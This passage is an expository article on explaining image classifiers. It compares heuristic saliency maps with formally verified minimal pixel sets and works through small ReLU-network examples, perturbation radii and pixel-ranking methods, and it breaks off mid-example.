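# Heuristic and formal explanations of image classifiers: how the ranking of pixels shapes them and what each kind misses

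## Background: two ways to explain an image classifier's decision

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed number of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9 or types of traffic sign. An explanation of one of its decisions identifies the part of the picture that the decision depends on. Researchers compute such explanations in two ways. A heuristic explanation typically gives every pixel or image region a score for how much it matters, and the scores come from the network's gradients, from samples or from a simpler model fitted to the network. A formal explanation is a set of pixels together with a proof that these pixels suffice for the decision. The algorithms that compute formal explanations test the pixels one after another, usually in an order taken from a heuristic ranking.

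### The classifier and its margin

The classifier is a function $f$ that takes the brightness values of the pixels, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and returns a score $f_j(x)$ for each class $j$. The predicted class $c$ is the one with the highest score. Many networks end with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities but keeps their order, so it does not change the predicted class.

The margin is the lead of the predicted class over its nearest rival:

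$$f_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x)$$

A change to the image alters the decision when it makes the margin negative. A formal explanation therefore guarantees that, as long as certain pixels keep their values, no allowed change to the others can make the margin negative.

### One handwritten digit, explained twice

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) starts from a handwritten 2, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels. A saliency map of this image gives each of the 784 pixels a score, which a viewer can display as a heat map. Some heuristic methods work with patches instead of single pixels. *VERIX* divides the image into three segments and points out that a method that selects the most prominent segments would keep the two containing the visible figure and drop the background, as most people would.

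The formal explanation of the same digit looks different. It contains the white pixels that form the outline of the 2, but also a scattering of black pixels from the background. Wu and colleagues suggest why. If the white pixels at the bottom could change, the digit might turn into a 7, and the pixels on the left and in the middle have to stay dark to rule out a 0 or a 3. (They drew the altered digits by hand, so to speak, to give an intuition; the explanation itself came out of their program.)

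The pixels in this set are not ranked by importance. The proof is also only about the network's behavior, so if the network had misread the 2, the same program would have produced an equally valid explanation of the wrong answer.

### Sufficient, minimal and minimum

Fixing a pixel means holding it at its value in the image, and freeing it means letting it vary within the allowed changes. A set of pixels is sufficient if fixing them keeps the decision the same under every allowed change to the rest. The whole image is always sufficient, but it is useless as an explanation. A minimal explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any single pixel is removed. A minimum explanation is a sufficient set with the fewest possible pixels.

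Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, give a network small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs, which can stand for three pixels with a brightness anywhere from 0 to 4, and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_3), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Class 1 gets the score $h_1 - 4h_2$ and class 2 gets $-h_1 + 4h_2$. For the image (1, 1, 3), the hidden units equal 5 and 0, so the scores are 5 and −5, and the network picks class 1 with a margin of 10.

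A little algebra reduces the whole network to one rule. Class 1 wins whenever

$$6x_1 + 5x_3 \geq 4x_2$$

With pixels 1 and 3 fixed, the left side is 21. The right side can reach at most 16, when pixel 2 is at full brightness, so {1, 3} is a sufficient set. With only pixel 3 fixed, the left side can fall to 15, which is just too low, and with only pixel 1 fixed, it can fall to 6. Neither pixel can be dropped, so {1, 3} is a minimal explanation. {1, 2} and {2, 3} are also minimal explanations, so this image has three, and no pixel appears in all of them.

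If the value of pixel 3 rises from 3 to 4, that pixel alone contributes 20 to the left side, which exceeds 16, so {3} is sufficient. The set {1, 2} is still sufficient (6 against 4), and removing either pixel would make it insufficient. It is therefore a minimal explanation, but it has twice as many pixels as {3}, the only minimum one.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of explanation require different amounts of computation. According to *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018), a minimal explanation takes one proof attempt per pixel, while a minimum explanation can take exponentially many. For this reason, Wu and colleagues settle for minimal explanations on images. They call such an explanation "optimal", meaning that no single pixel can be removed from it.

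### What a verifier does and why its task is hard

For three pixels, one inequality was enough to answer the question. For a real network, researchers use a verifier, a program that takes the network and a claim of the form "if the input lies in this range, the output has this property". Here the range holds the fixed pixels at their values and lets the freed ones vary, and the property is that the predicted class stays the same. The verifier may prove the claim, find a counterexample (an image within the range that the network puts in another class), or return no answer because its method is too coarse or its time has run out. Wu and colleagues allow 300 seconds per question.

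Sampling cannot replace this. Brightness is continuous in these definitions, so freeing even one pixel allows infinitely many images. Even if a thousand samples all keep the class, the other images remain unchecked.

The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which is either on (passing its input through) or off (giving 0). As long as no ReLU switches, the scores are linear functions of the pixels, and linear problems are easy for a computer. The whole network is therefore piecewise linear. As *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains, a solver that treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases may end up going through every combination, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. The simple digit classifier of Wu and colleagues has twenty ReLUs, which already gives up to about a million combinations, and a larger one in the same paper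 has 50,960 ReLUs.

Verifiers can usually avoid most of this work. An early one, described in *Reluplex* (2017) by Guy Katz and colleagues, delays splitting into cases for as long as it can, and it could handle networks ten times larger than earlier techniques could analyse. Its running time is still exponential in the worst case. Wu and colleagues cite the same work for the result that checking such a claim on a piecewise-linear network is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that running the network on a proposed counterexample is a quick way to confirm it, but no known method can find a counterexample or rule one out in reasonable time for every network. A minimal explanation of one small digit image requires 784 such checks.

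### Where the two kinds of explanation come from

Two early heuristic methods for explaining deep image classifiers appeared in 2013. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score, using the gradient of that score. They credit work from 2010 with a similar technique for Bayesian classifiers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of the image and observed how the classifier's output changed, a method now known as occlusion.

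LIME followed three years later, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). It fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image and returns a weight for each patch of similar pixels. It works on any classifier because it needs only the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin also require explanations to be readable, arguing that nobody can follow one in which hundreds or thousands of features each contribute.

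In 2018 the same three researchers published Anchors, which returns a set of patches instead of a list of weights. If the image keeps these patches and the rest is filled in at random from some assumed distribution, the classifier will very probably give the same answer. An anchor is therefore close to a sufficient set, but with a high probability in place of a proof. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) describes an anchor as a probabilistic extension of its own notion, the prime-implicant explanation.

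In logic, a prime implicant is a condition that guarantees a conclusion but would no longer do so if any part of it were removed. Shih and colleagues applied the term to classifiers with a limited number of discrete features, which they translated into decision diagrams so that an algorithm could extract the explanations exactly. In their running example, a university admits a student who has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and has good grades. Each of these combinations guarantees admission: experience and grades; experience, first application and exam; first application, exam and grades. In another example, a classifier identified an American congressman as a Republican from 16 votes, and they counted 30 such explanations for that decision, the shortest with nine votes.

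Ignatiev and colleagues brought the idea to neural networks. They encoded the network as constraints and used a general-purpose solver to check, feature by feature, whether the prediction still followed. They called the results abductive explanations, after abduction, or reasoning from an observation back to something that would entail it. Their digit networks were tiny, with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons, and only had to tell two digits apart.

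VeriX (Wu et al.) handles larger networks and colour images. It also limits how far a freed pixel may change, an idea taken from work on text. It tests the pixels in an order set by a ranking modelled on occlusion, so its formal algorithm includes a technique from the heuristic tradition.

Researchers who work on formal explanations have criticized heuristic ones. Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, call saliency maps and model-agnostic methods such as LIME unsound. They give the example of a bank loan, where an explanation that fits both an approved application and a declined one does not explain why the bank declined. Wu and colleagues imagine a diagnosis model whose explanation mentions only a patient's skin lesions, although patients with similar lesions and a different skin tone get a different diagnosis. The explanation would be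 wrong and would hide a bias.

Both examples count against an explanation when someone reads it as a claim that the highlighted pixels are sufficient for the decision. A gradient map only ranks pixels by their influence close to the given image, and this ranking can be correct even when the top pixels don't guarantee the decision. Izza and colleagues concede that formal explanations are often too large to handle easily. A proven set of several hundred pixels is open to the objection about readability that Ribeiro and colleagues raised in 2016.

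### The image sets, and two open questions

Three public collections of small pictures recur in the experiments.

| Image set | Content | Image size | Pixels | Brightness values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 784 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, 43 classes | 32 × 32, colour | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles, 10 classes | 32 × 32, colour | 1,024 | 3,072 |

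The GTSRB size is the one Wu and colleagues use, and they keep only the ten most frequent signs. A colour pixel has three brightness values, for red, green and blue, so interpreting the size of an explanation on GTSRB or CIFAR-10 requires knowing whether it counts pixels or values.

The order in which we free pixels can change a formal explanation, even in the three-pixel network. For the image (1, 1, 4), we can free the pixels one at a time, keeping fixed only those that the decision needs. Going from left to right leaves {3}, and going from right to left leaves {1, 2}. Both answers are correct, but the second is twice as large. The image sets are used to study how the order affects formal explanations when there are hundreds of pixels, and which heuristic ranking supplies a good order.

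The image (1, 1, 3) shows a different problem. The second hidden unit is off for this image, so a small change to pixel 2 has no effect on either score, and a gradient map assigns the pixel exactly zero. Yet pixel 2 belongs to two of the three minimal explanations. Do commonly used heuristic maps also miss pixels in real images that a formal method would find?

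## Choosing which changes to the other pixels are allowed

In the three-pixel network, a freed pixel could take any brightness from 0 to 4. A narrower range would have produced different explanations, so anyone who wants a formal explanation has to choose the range before ranking the pixels or running a verifier.

### Sufficient at a given radius

Let $x$ be the image, $c$ its predicted class, $\varepsilon$ the radius and $A$ a set of pixels. $A$ is sufficient at this radius if the network assigns class $c$ to every image $x'$ that satisfies

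$$x'_i = x_i \ \text{ for } i \in A, \qquad |x'_i - x_i| \leq \varepsilon \ \text{ for } i \notin A$$

The limit applies to each pixel separately, so all the freed pixels may change by the full $\varepsilon$ at once. Wu and colleagues also allow a limit on the combined change, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others.

Every pixel $i$ in a minimal explanation $A$ must also have a counterexample, which is an image that agrees with $x$ on the rest of $A$, stays within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ everywhere else, and gets a different class. The counterexample shows how the class could change if pixel $i$ were free. For a handwritten 1, Wu and colleagues marked which pixels had counterexamples that the network classified as an 8, which as a 5 and which as a 2.

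The three-pixel network shows how much the choice of $\varepsilon$ matters. Its output is class 1 whenever $6x_1 + 5x_3 \geq 4x_2$, and the image was (1, 1, 3). The brightness range is 4, so a freed pixel can move by up to 1 at a radius of 25% and by up to 2 at a radius of 50%, though never below 0 or above 4.

| Radius | Minimal explanations of (1, 1, 3) |
|---|---|
| 25% | the empty set |
| 50% | {2} and {3} |
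| 100% | {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} |

At a radius of 25%, the worst allowed image is (0, 2, 2), where the left side is 10 and the right side is 8, so the prediction stays class 1 even with every pixel free. At 50%, fixing either of the other two pixels is enough, but fixing pixel 1 alone is not, because (1, 3, 1) gives 11 on the left and 12 on the right. Pixel 1 therefore belongs to no minimal explanation at 50%, though it belongs to two at 100%, so whether a pixel matters at all can depend on the radius.

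An empty explanation means that the network is robust at the chosen radius, so no allowed change to any part of the image alters the decision. Such an explanation doesn't single out any pixels, and Wu and colleagues note that a meaningful one then requires a larger radius. The explanation is the whole image when every pixel can alter the decision if changed by itself.

### Any value, or only nearby values

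Early formal work put no limit on the changes. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) places Shih and colleagues, Ignatiev and colleagues, and a 2020 paper by Darwiche and Hirth in this group. Having no limit was natural for the congressman's voting record, since a vote is either for or against. But a pixel has a range of values, and without a limit a black pixel in the background may turn white.

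Allowing unlimited changes can make an explanation useless. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) explain why a classifier with three real-valued inputs assigns (1, 1, 1) to class 1. The classifier returns class 1 if $0 < x_1 < 2$ and $4x_1 \geq x_2 + x_3$. If freed inputs can take any value, freeing any one of the three can break a condition, so the explanation is the entire input. If the changes may add up to at most 1, fixing $x_1$ is enough, because $x_2 + x_3$ is then at most 3 and $4x_1$ is 4.

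La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem with text in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*. A language network represents each word as a list of numbers, and they found that if those numbers could change freely, the explanation of a film review would in most cases be the whole review. Even a limit on the changes could be too loose. With a radius of 0.1, the smallest explanation of one ten-word review of a Lord of the Rings sequel already contained every word. They therefore also tried a limit based on vocabulary, in which they took the $k$ words with the numbers most similar to each word's and allowed any values inside the smallest box around them. This keeps the changes near actual words, although the box also contains points that correspond to no word.

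Images have no vocabulary, so Wu and colleagues limited the changes only by a radius. They objected to unlimited changes because these allow every possible input, which they considered neither necessary nor realistic.

A smaller radius gives a weaker guarantee. An explanation proven at 5% doesn't cover a sticker on a traffic sign, or anything else that changes a pixel by more than that. Wu and colleagues used 5% for a network that estimates from wing-camera images how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centre line. They suggested that the estimate would stay acceptable under modest changes, such as different brightness in different weather. But the proof covers only images in which the explanation's pixels stay fixed, and clouds darken the whole picture, including those pixels.

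### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image within $\varepsilon$ of the original that the network puts in a different class. The set $A$ is sufficient exactly when no adversarial example leaves $A$ unchanged. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a minimal explanation as an irreducible reason for the model "not to have an adversarial example" at that distance.

They also proved a connection between adversarial examples and explanations. The decision can change if all the pixels that an adversarial example changes are free to vary. A sufficient set must therefore contain at least one pixel from each such group, because otherwise the adversarial example would still be possible. The minimal explanations are the sets that meet this condition and would fail it if any pixel were removed. For the image (1, 1, 3) at 50%, the decision changes only if pixels 2 and 3 change together,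 as in (1, 3, 1). Fixing either one prevents this, so the minimal explanations are {2} and {3}, and neither includes pixel 1.

This link is very useful in practice because researchers had already spent years building tools that search for adversarial examples or prove that there are none. Any of these tools can test a candidate explanation if it can hold particular pixels fixed, reports only genuine adversarial examples, and finds one whenever one exists. In practice, tools often fail the last of these requirements because they run out of time. When that happens, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the pixel being tested fixed, which preserves sufficiency but may leave the explanation larger than necessary.

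Earlier logic-based methods could explain networks with a few tens of ReLUs. Huang and Marques-Silva used a verifier called Marabou to compute explanations for 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Those networks have only five inputs, so the experiment provides little evidence about images with hundreds of pixels. Explanations took longer to compute at a radius of 0.1 than at 0.05 because the verifier had a larger space to search.

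### How the radius changes an explanation

Wu and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a handwritten 0. At a radius of 100%, where a freed pixel can take any brightness, their program could free only some of the pixels. It freed more at 10%, still more at 5%, and all of them at 1%, which left the explanation empty. When they coloured each pixel by the radius at which it became free, the shape of the 0 was visible. They call the choice of radius "non-trivial" and leave it to the user, depending on the application.

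A minimum explanation, which is a sufficient set with the fewest pixels, can't get smaller as the radius increases. A set that is sufficient at 10% is also sufficient at 5%, because every image allowed at 5% is also allowed at 10%.

A minimal explanation can behave differently, because it depends on the order in which a program tries to free the pixels. Suppose the margin is 10 and the program tries pixels a, b and c in that order. At a small radius, freeing a can lower the margin by up to 9 points, and freeing b or c can lower it by up to 2 each. The program frees a and then has to keep both b and c. At twice the radius, freeing a can lower the margin by up to 18 points, but b and c can still lower it by only 2 each because they already reach full black at the small radius. The program then has to keep a but can free b and c, so the explanation shrinks from two pixels to one.

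The number of minimal explanations can fall as the distance grows. Huang and Marques-Silva write that it never does, but in the three-pixel network the image (1, 1, 4) has three minimal explanations at 50%, each a single pixel, and only two at 100%, {3} and {1, 2}.

Published experiments use very different radii. The table lists those used by Wu and colleagues and those in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), which uses both small and large networks. It also gives each radius in brightness levels, since these images are stored with levels from 0 to 255.

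| Experiment | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (VeriX) | 5% (about 13 levels) | 0.5% (about 1 level) | – |
| De Palma and colleagues, 20 ReLUs | 10% (about 26 levels) | 5% (about 13 levels) | – |
| De Palma and colleagues, about 25,000 ReLUs | 25% (about 64 levels) | – | 3.1% (8 levels) |
| De Palma and colleagues, about 230,000 ReLUs | 25% (about 64 levels) | – | 6.3% (16 levels) |

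On traffic signs, Wu and colleagues let a freed pixel change by roughly one brightness level, which nobody would notice. The resulting explanation identifies the pixels that have to stay almost exactly as they are if all the others may change by that amount. This claim is much narrower than what a viewer would infer from a picture of a sign with some pixels highlighted.

Some of the spread comes from the networks. De Palma and colleagues trained one of their two larger digit networks against changes of up to 20% and took the other, already trained against such changes, from earlier work. Where that training succeeds, explanations at or below 20% are empty, so only a larger radius can be informative for those images. Computing time probably plays a part too. Wu and colleagues report that a quick approximate proof often sufficed at 0.5%, whereas the verifier often had to search exhaustively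 at 5%.

We therefore can't compare explanation sizes across these rows. On MNIST, Wu and colleagues report an average of 180.6 pixels at a radius of 5%, and De Palma and colleagues report 70.9 at 10% for their smallest network. The average is smaller at the larger radius, even though doubling the radius makes sufficiency harder to achieve. The networks were also trained differently and the programs order the pixels differently, so we can't isolate the effect of the radius from these two averages. A fair comparison of two methods needs the same network, images and radius.

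### The objection that the allowed images are unnatural

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, but the definition lets each freed pixel change independently. Most of the images it allows therefore look like the original with added noise, and at a large radius they may not look like anything recognisable. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), an overview of the field, lists the general form of this objection, that formal explanations cover every point in the input space, including many that are not realistic inputs.

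The objection matters because a single counterexample is enough to keep a pixel in the explanation. If that counterexample could never occur as a real picture, the explanation is larger than it needs to be for natural images.

Limiting the radius only partly excludes unnatural images. Wu and colleagues suggest that an appropriate radius can ensure that counterexamples come from the same distribution as the data. But even a small radius allows patterns in which each pixel moves in exactly the direction that reduces the margin most. A camera is very unlikely to produce such a pattern, though an attacker can do so deliberately. The allowed changes should therefore include unnatural images if the classifier has to withstand attackers, but the case for including them is much weaker if the question is how it treats ordinary pictures.

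Heuristic methods face the same objection. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) raised it against Shapley explanations, which divide credit for a prediction among the features. The usual implementations assume that features are uncorrelated, and Frye and colleagues showed that this assumption can lead to incorrect explanations.

#### Ruling out impossible inputs

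The most direct reply is to specify which inputs are possible and require the decision to hold only for those. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) study this approach in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*. For example, suppose a classifier takes two features, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if at least one of them is 1. For the input (0, 0) it returns 0, and the explanation has to fix both features. But if (1, 0) can't occur, fixing the second feature at 0 forces the first to be 0 as well, so the second feature is a sufficient explanation by itself. Cooper and Amgoud prove that every ordinary minimal explanation contains one that is minimal under the constraints, so explanations can get smaller.

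They also found a serious drawback. If the constraint stays the same but the classifier uses only the first feature, then that feature is an explanation for (0, 0), as it should be. But the second feature is also an explanation, even though the classifier never uses it, because its value determines the value of the first. In an image full of correlated pixels, a constrained explanation could likewise consist of pixels that the network does not use.

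Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous and remove them by comparing coverage, the set of possible inputs to which an explanation applies. Fixing the first feature at 0 covers both (0, 0) and (0, 1), while fixing the second at 0 covers only (0, 0), so they discard the second explanation. Finding explanations this way is much harder than finding ordinary ones. Working from a sample of inputs takes much less computation, but the explanations of different decisions may then no longer be coherent with one another.

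One complaint Frye and colleagues make about the usual Shapley values is that they can hide a model's implicit dependence on a sensitive attribute. If a model depends on gender through other features that correlate with it, an auditor would want the explanation to mention gender. So a feature that Cooper and Amgoud would discard as superfluous may be the one the auditor is looking for. Which of them is right depends on whether we want to know which features the network uses in its computation or which features its decisions correlate with.

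Constraints are also harder to write down for images. "Only women can be pregnant" is easy to state, but nobody has a comparable list of rules for photographs. One substitute is to fill in the freed pixels with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) warns that such a model introduces its own errors. If it has learned that pictures of horses often carry a tag naming the source of the image, it will add a tag whenever the fixed pixels show a horse. A classifier that recognises horses only by the tag would then keep answering "horse" whenever the horse's pixels are fixed. Those pixels would look sufficient, which would hide the classifier's reliance on the tag.

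#### Choosing the images that count

In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) define an explanation relative to a set $K$ of images, and whoever asks for the explanation chooses $K$. Earlier work that they build on took $K$ to be all possible images. They observe that most existing explanation tools for images fit their definition if $K$ consists of the original image and all partly covered versions of it.

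Chockler and Halpern's main example is a classifier that labels a brain scan "no tumor". Tumours are rare, so among scans from the general population almost any pixel would seem to explain this label, since nearly every scan that shares the pixel also gets "no tumor". They suggest using scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring a probability very close to 1. A good explanation would then have to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites. Another option is to let only the suspicious regions vary and set everything else to a neutral colour, which is close to how a radiologist would argue.

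This approach uses probabilities instead of covering every image, so it gives up the proof that defines a formal explanation. Chockler and Halpern also concede that no current method handles causal connections between pixels, and that applying their full definition may take a lot of computation.

The experiments with verifiers on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 all use the plain radius, which is easy to state and to pass to a verifier as a range for each pixel. The objection therefore applies to their results, but users can check how much it matters in a given case. When the verifier has resolved every query, each fixed pixel has a counterexample image, which a user can display to judge whether anything like it could ever reach the classifier.

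## Ranking the pixels: gradients, occlusion, LIME and proven bounds

After settling the allowed changes, someone computing a formal explanation has to choose the order in which to try freeing the pixels. The least important usually go first, because each freed pixel can use up some of the margin, and one that uses little leaves more for the rest. Choosing this order requires a score for every pixel. The same scores make up a saliency map, so anything that distorts the ranking also distorts the map people use to see why the network decided as it did.

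### The gradient of the margin

The gradient measures how fast the margin changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter and all the others stay as they are. If $m(x)$ is the margin and $r$ is the rival class with the highest score, pixel $i$ gets the score

$$g_i = \left|\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\right| = \left|\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial f_r}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The ranking uses the absolute value because a freed pixel may get darker or brighter. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training networks, computes all the derivatives in one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ranking 784 pixels therefore takes about as much computation as classifying a few images, which is less than any other ranking needs. Simonyan and colleagues took the gradient of the class score alone. The gradient of the margin also accounts for the rival class, which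 matters for pixels that affect both classes.

The three-pixel network whose rule was $6x_1 + 5x_3 \geq 4x_2$ shows that a gradient can miss a pixel that matters. For the image (1, 1, 3), the second hidden unit is off, so the margin close to this image is $4x_1 + 2x_3$. The gradient is therefore 4 for pixel 1, 0 for pixel 2 and 2 for pixel 3. But at a radius of 50%, the minimal explanations of this image are {2} and {3}. Pixel 1 is in neither of them despite ranking highest, and pixel 2 is a complete explanation by itself despite its score of zero. The gradient correctly describes the margin in the immediate neighbourhood of the image, but a radius of 50% reaches well beyond that.

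A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel's brightness:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}$$

This estimates how much the margin would fall if the pixel went from its present value to 0, assuming that the slope stays the same all the way. It needs the same two passes. For the image (1, 1, 3) the scores are 4, 0 and 6, so pixel 3 overtakes pixel 1. They also add up to the margin of 10, which makes them easy to read as shares of the decision. (The sum works out because this network has no constant terms. Most networks have them, and then the scores generally don't add up to the margin.)

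A black pixel has brightness 0, so the multiplication gives it a score of 0 even if brightening it would strongly change the network's output.

### Changing one pixel at a time

Occlusion runs the network on the altered image and measures the drop, so it doesn't have to assume a constant slope. Zeiler and Fergus covered whole patches, while VeriX, the program of Wu and colleagues, changes single pixels. If $x^{(i)}$ is the image with only pixel $i$ altered, the sensitivity of that pixel is

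$$s_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x^{(i)})$$

The two usual alterations are deletion, which sets the pixel to 0, and reversal, which subtracts its value from the maximum brightness, so that black becomes white. The program then sorts the pixels from the smallest drop to the largest and tries to free them in that order. The ranking takes one run of the network for each pixel and one for the original image, or 785 runs for an MNIST digit. It needs only the network's outputs, so it also works when gradients are unavailable.

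Deletion and gradient times input both give a black pixel a score of exactly 0, because deletion sets the pixel to the value it already has and gradient times input multiplies by 0. Most of an MNIST image is black, so several hundred pixels tie at zero and count as unimportant. Yet the formal explanation of the handwritten 2 included black background pixels. Both rankings therefore treat these pixels the same as one in a far corner that makes no difference. Wu and colleagues use reversal on MNIST for this reason, since it tests the change that a black pixel can actually undergo. They use deletion on the traffic signs of GTSRB.

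That second choice may have affected which explanations were found. For signs with dark shapes on a white background, such as "road work" and "no passing", Wu and colleagues report that the essential features lie in that background. Deletion changes white pixels a lot and dark ones hardly at all, so the dark shapes tend to come early in the order and have the best chance of being freed. The explanations are proven whatever the order, but an image usually has many minimal explanations, and the ranking may have helped to select one in the white area.

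Reversal leaves a pixel at half brightness unchanged, so the pixel scores 0, just as a black pixel does under deletion. This limitation hardly matters for MNIST, where most pixels are close to black or white, but it would matter for photographs.

Both alterations also test each pixel in only one direction. In the image (1, 1, 3), with a brightness range of 0 to 4, reversal raises pixel 1 from 1 to 3, and the margin grows by 8 points. This counts as a drop of −8, the lowest of the three, so pixel 1 comes first in the order, as the most harmless. Yet darkening it to 0 would reduce the margin from 10 points to 6. A signed score of this kind can rank a pixel as harmless even when the opposite change would reduce the margin. Dropping the sign doesn't fix this, because the size of a gain in one direction is a poor guide to the loss in the other.

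Wu and colleagues define the sensitivity on the class score either before or after the softmax, and the two choices can rank the pixels differently. If changing a pixel lowers the scores of all classes by the same amount, the raw score of the predicted class falls, but its probability stays the same because it also depends on the other classes' scores.

### Proven bounds on the worst change

In presenting their later program, VeriX+, Wu and colleagues criticise their earlier ranking for ignoring the radius. Reversal turns a black pixel white, although the explanation may only need to withstand a change of 5%. A pixel that matters a great deal when it turns white may be harmless at 5%, and vice versa.

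VeriX+ therefore lets one pixel range over $[x_i - \varepsilon,\, x_i + \varepsilon]$, holds the others at their values, and computes a number $b_i$ that the score of the predicted class provably can't fall below:

$$b_i \;\leq\; \min_{|x'_i - x_i| \leq \varepsilon} f_c(x')$$

The program sorts the pixels by $b_i$ from high to low. A high bound means changing that pixel alone can't lower the predicted class's score much, so the program tries to free it early. The calculation also gives an upper bound and bounds for the other classes, but Wu and colleagues found by experiment that the lower bound for the predicted class alone ranked the pixels most effectively.

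#### How the bounds work

The simplest way to get such a bound is interval bound propagation. It starts with a range for the freed pixel and a single value for every other pixel, and carries ranges through the network layer by layer. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it takes the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with 0. At the last layer, the low end of the range for class $c$ is $b_i$.

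Interval propagation takes little more computation than an ordinary run of the network, but its ranges can be far too wide. Suppose two hidden units both equal the freed pixel, which ranges from 0 to 1, and the score is the first unit minus the second. The score is always 0, but interval propagation gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two units as if they could vary independently.

CROWN, the other method that VeriX+ can use, avoids this. When a ReLU might be on or off within the range, CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. This lets it write the lower bound on the score as a linear function of the pixels, in which the two units in the example cancel. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bound further, but takes more time.

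Either way, the ranking requires one bound calculation per pixel. VeriX+ runs these calculations in parallel, and FaVeX, the program by De Palma and colleagues, also does so, using a graphics processor.

A ranking doesn't have to be proven, because the verifier later checks each step of the explanation, and a bad order can't make a wrong explanation pass. A bound is useful for ranking because one calculation covers every value the pixel may take, while deletion and reversal each test a single value. A loose bound still harms the ranking, because it makes a pixel look more dangerous than it is.

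#### Where bounds and gradients agree

For a small radius, these calculations often tell us nothing that the gradient did not. If a pixel can move by $\varepsilon$ in both directions and no ReLU switches on the way, the score is a straight line in that pixel, and the largest possible drop is exactly

$$\varepsilon \cdot \left|\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

CROWN finds this value, so it ranks the pixels in the same order as the absolute gradient of the score, but with much more computation. The order can differ in two cases. First, interval propagation can give another order even at a tiny radius, because it adds up the effects along all routes through the network without letting opposite effects cancel. Second, a pixel that is already black can only get brighter, so if brightening it raises the score, changing it cannot lower the score, however large its gradient is. Wu and colleagues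 note that the range can be cut off at the limits of brightness when these are known. On MNIST, which has many black pixels, this should affect a large part of the order.

The rankings can diverge as the radius grows. The table gives the scores of the three pixels for the image (1, 1, 3), each as a change to the margin of 10.

| Ranking | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 0 | 2 |
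| Gradient times input | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Drop after deletion | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Drop after reversal | −8 | 0 | 4 |
| Largest drop at a radius of 25% | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Largest drop at a radius of 50% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Largest drop at a radius of 100% | 4 | 0 | 6 |

At 25%, where a pixel may move by one brightness level, the largest drop equals the gradient. Pixel 1 starts at a brightness of 1, so it can darken by only one level, and its largest drop stays at 4 at any larger radius. Pixel 3 starts at 3 and can darken by three levels. The two pixels tie at 50%, and at 100% their order is the reverse of the gradient's. Here, gradient times input matches the ranking at the full radius because no ReLU switches when a pixel goes to 0.

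#### Bounding the margin instead of the score

FaVeX makes one change to the ranking of VeriX+. For each pixel it computes a lower bound on the margin in the worst case:

$$\min_{|x'_i - x_i| \leq \varepsilon} \; \min_{j \neq c} \big(f_c(x') - f_j(x')\big)$$

De Palma and colleagues argue that bounding the margin is closer to what the verifier has to prove, since the decision holds exactly as long as the margin stays positive. A small example supports this. Suppose changing pixel a can lower the predicted class's score by 3 points but always lowers every rival's score by the same amount, while changing pixel b doesn't affect the predicted class's score but can raise a rival's by 3 points. VeriX+ ranks a as the more sensitive pixel and b as harmless, although only b threatens the decision. The bound on the margin correctly ranks b as more sensitive than a.

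In the tests of De Palma and colleagues, this ranking did not always lead to smaller explanations, and tighter bounds did not always help. On the digits, the ranking of VeriX+ did better, and plain interval bounds did better than the tighter α-CROWN. One likely reason is that each bound in these rankings covers a change to a single pixel, while the explanation must hold when hundreds of pixels change together, so a more exact bound on one pixel is less useful.

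Pixel 2, for example, correctly scores 0 in every row of the table, because no change to it alone lowers the margin. Changing it lowers the margin only when pixel 1 or pixel 3 gets darker at the same time, so that the second hidden unit switches on.

### Two pixels that can replace each other

The opposite case, in which pixels back each other up, is at least as troublesome. Take a classifier with three pixels that can each be 0 or 1, and let it accept an image when this score is positive:

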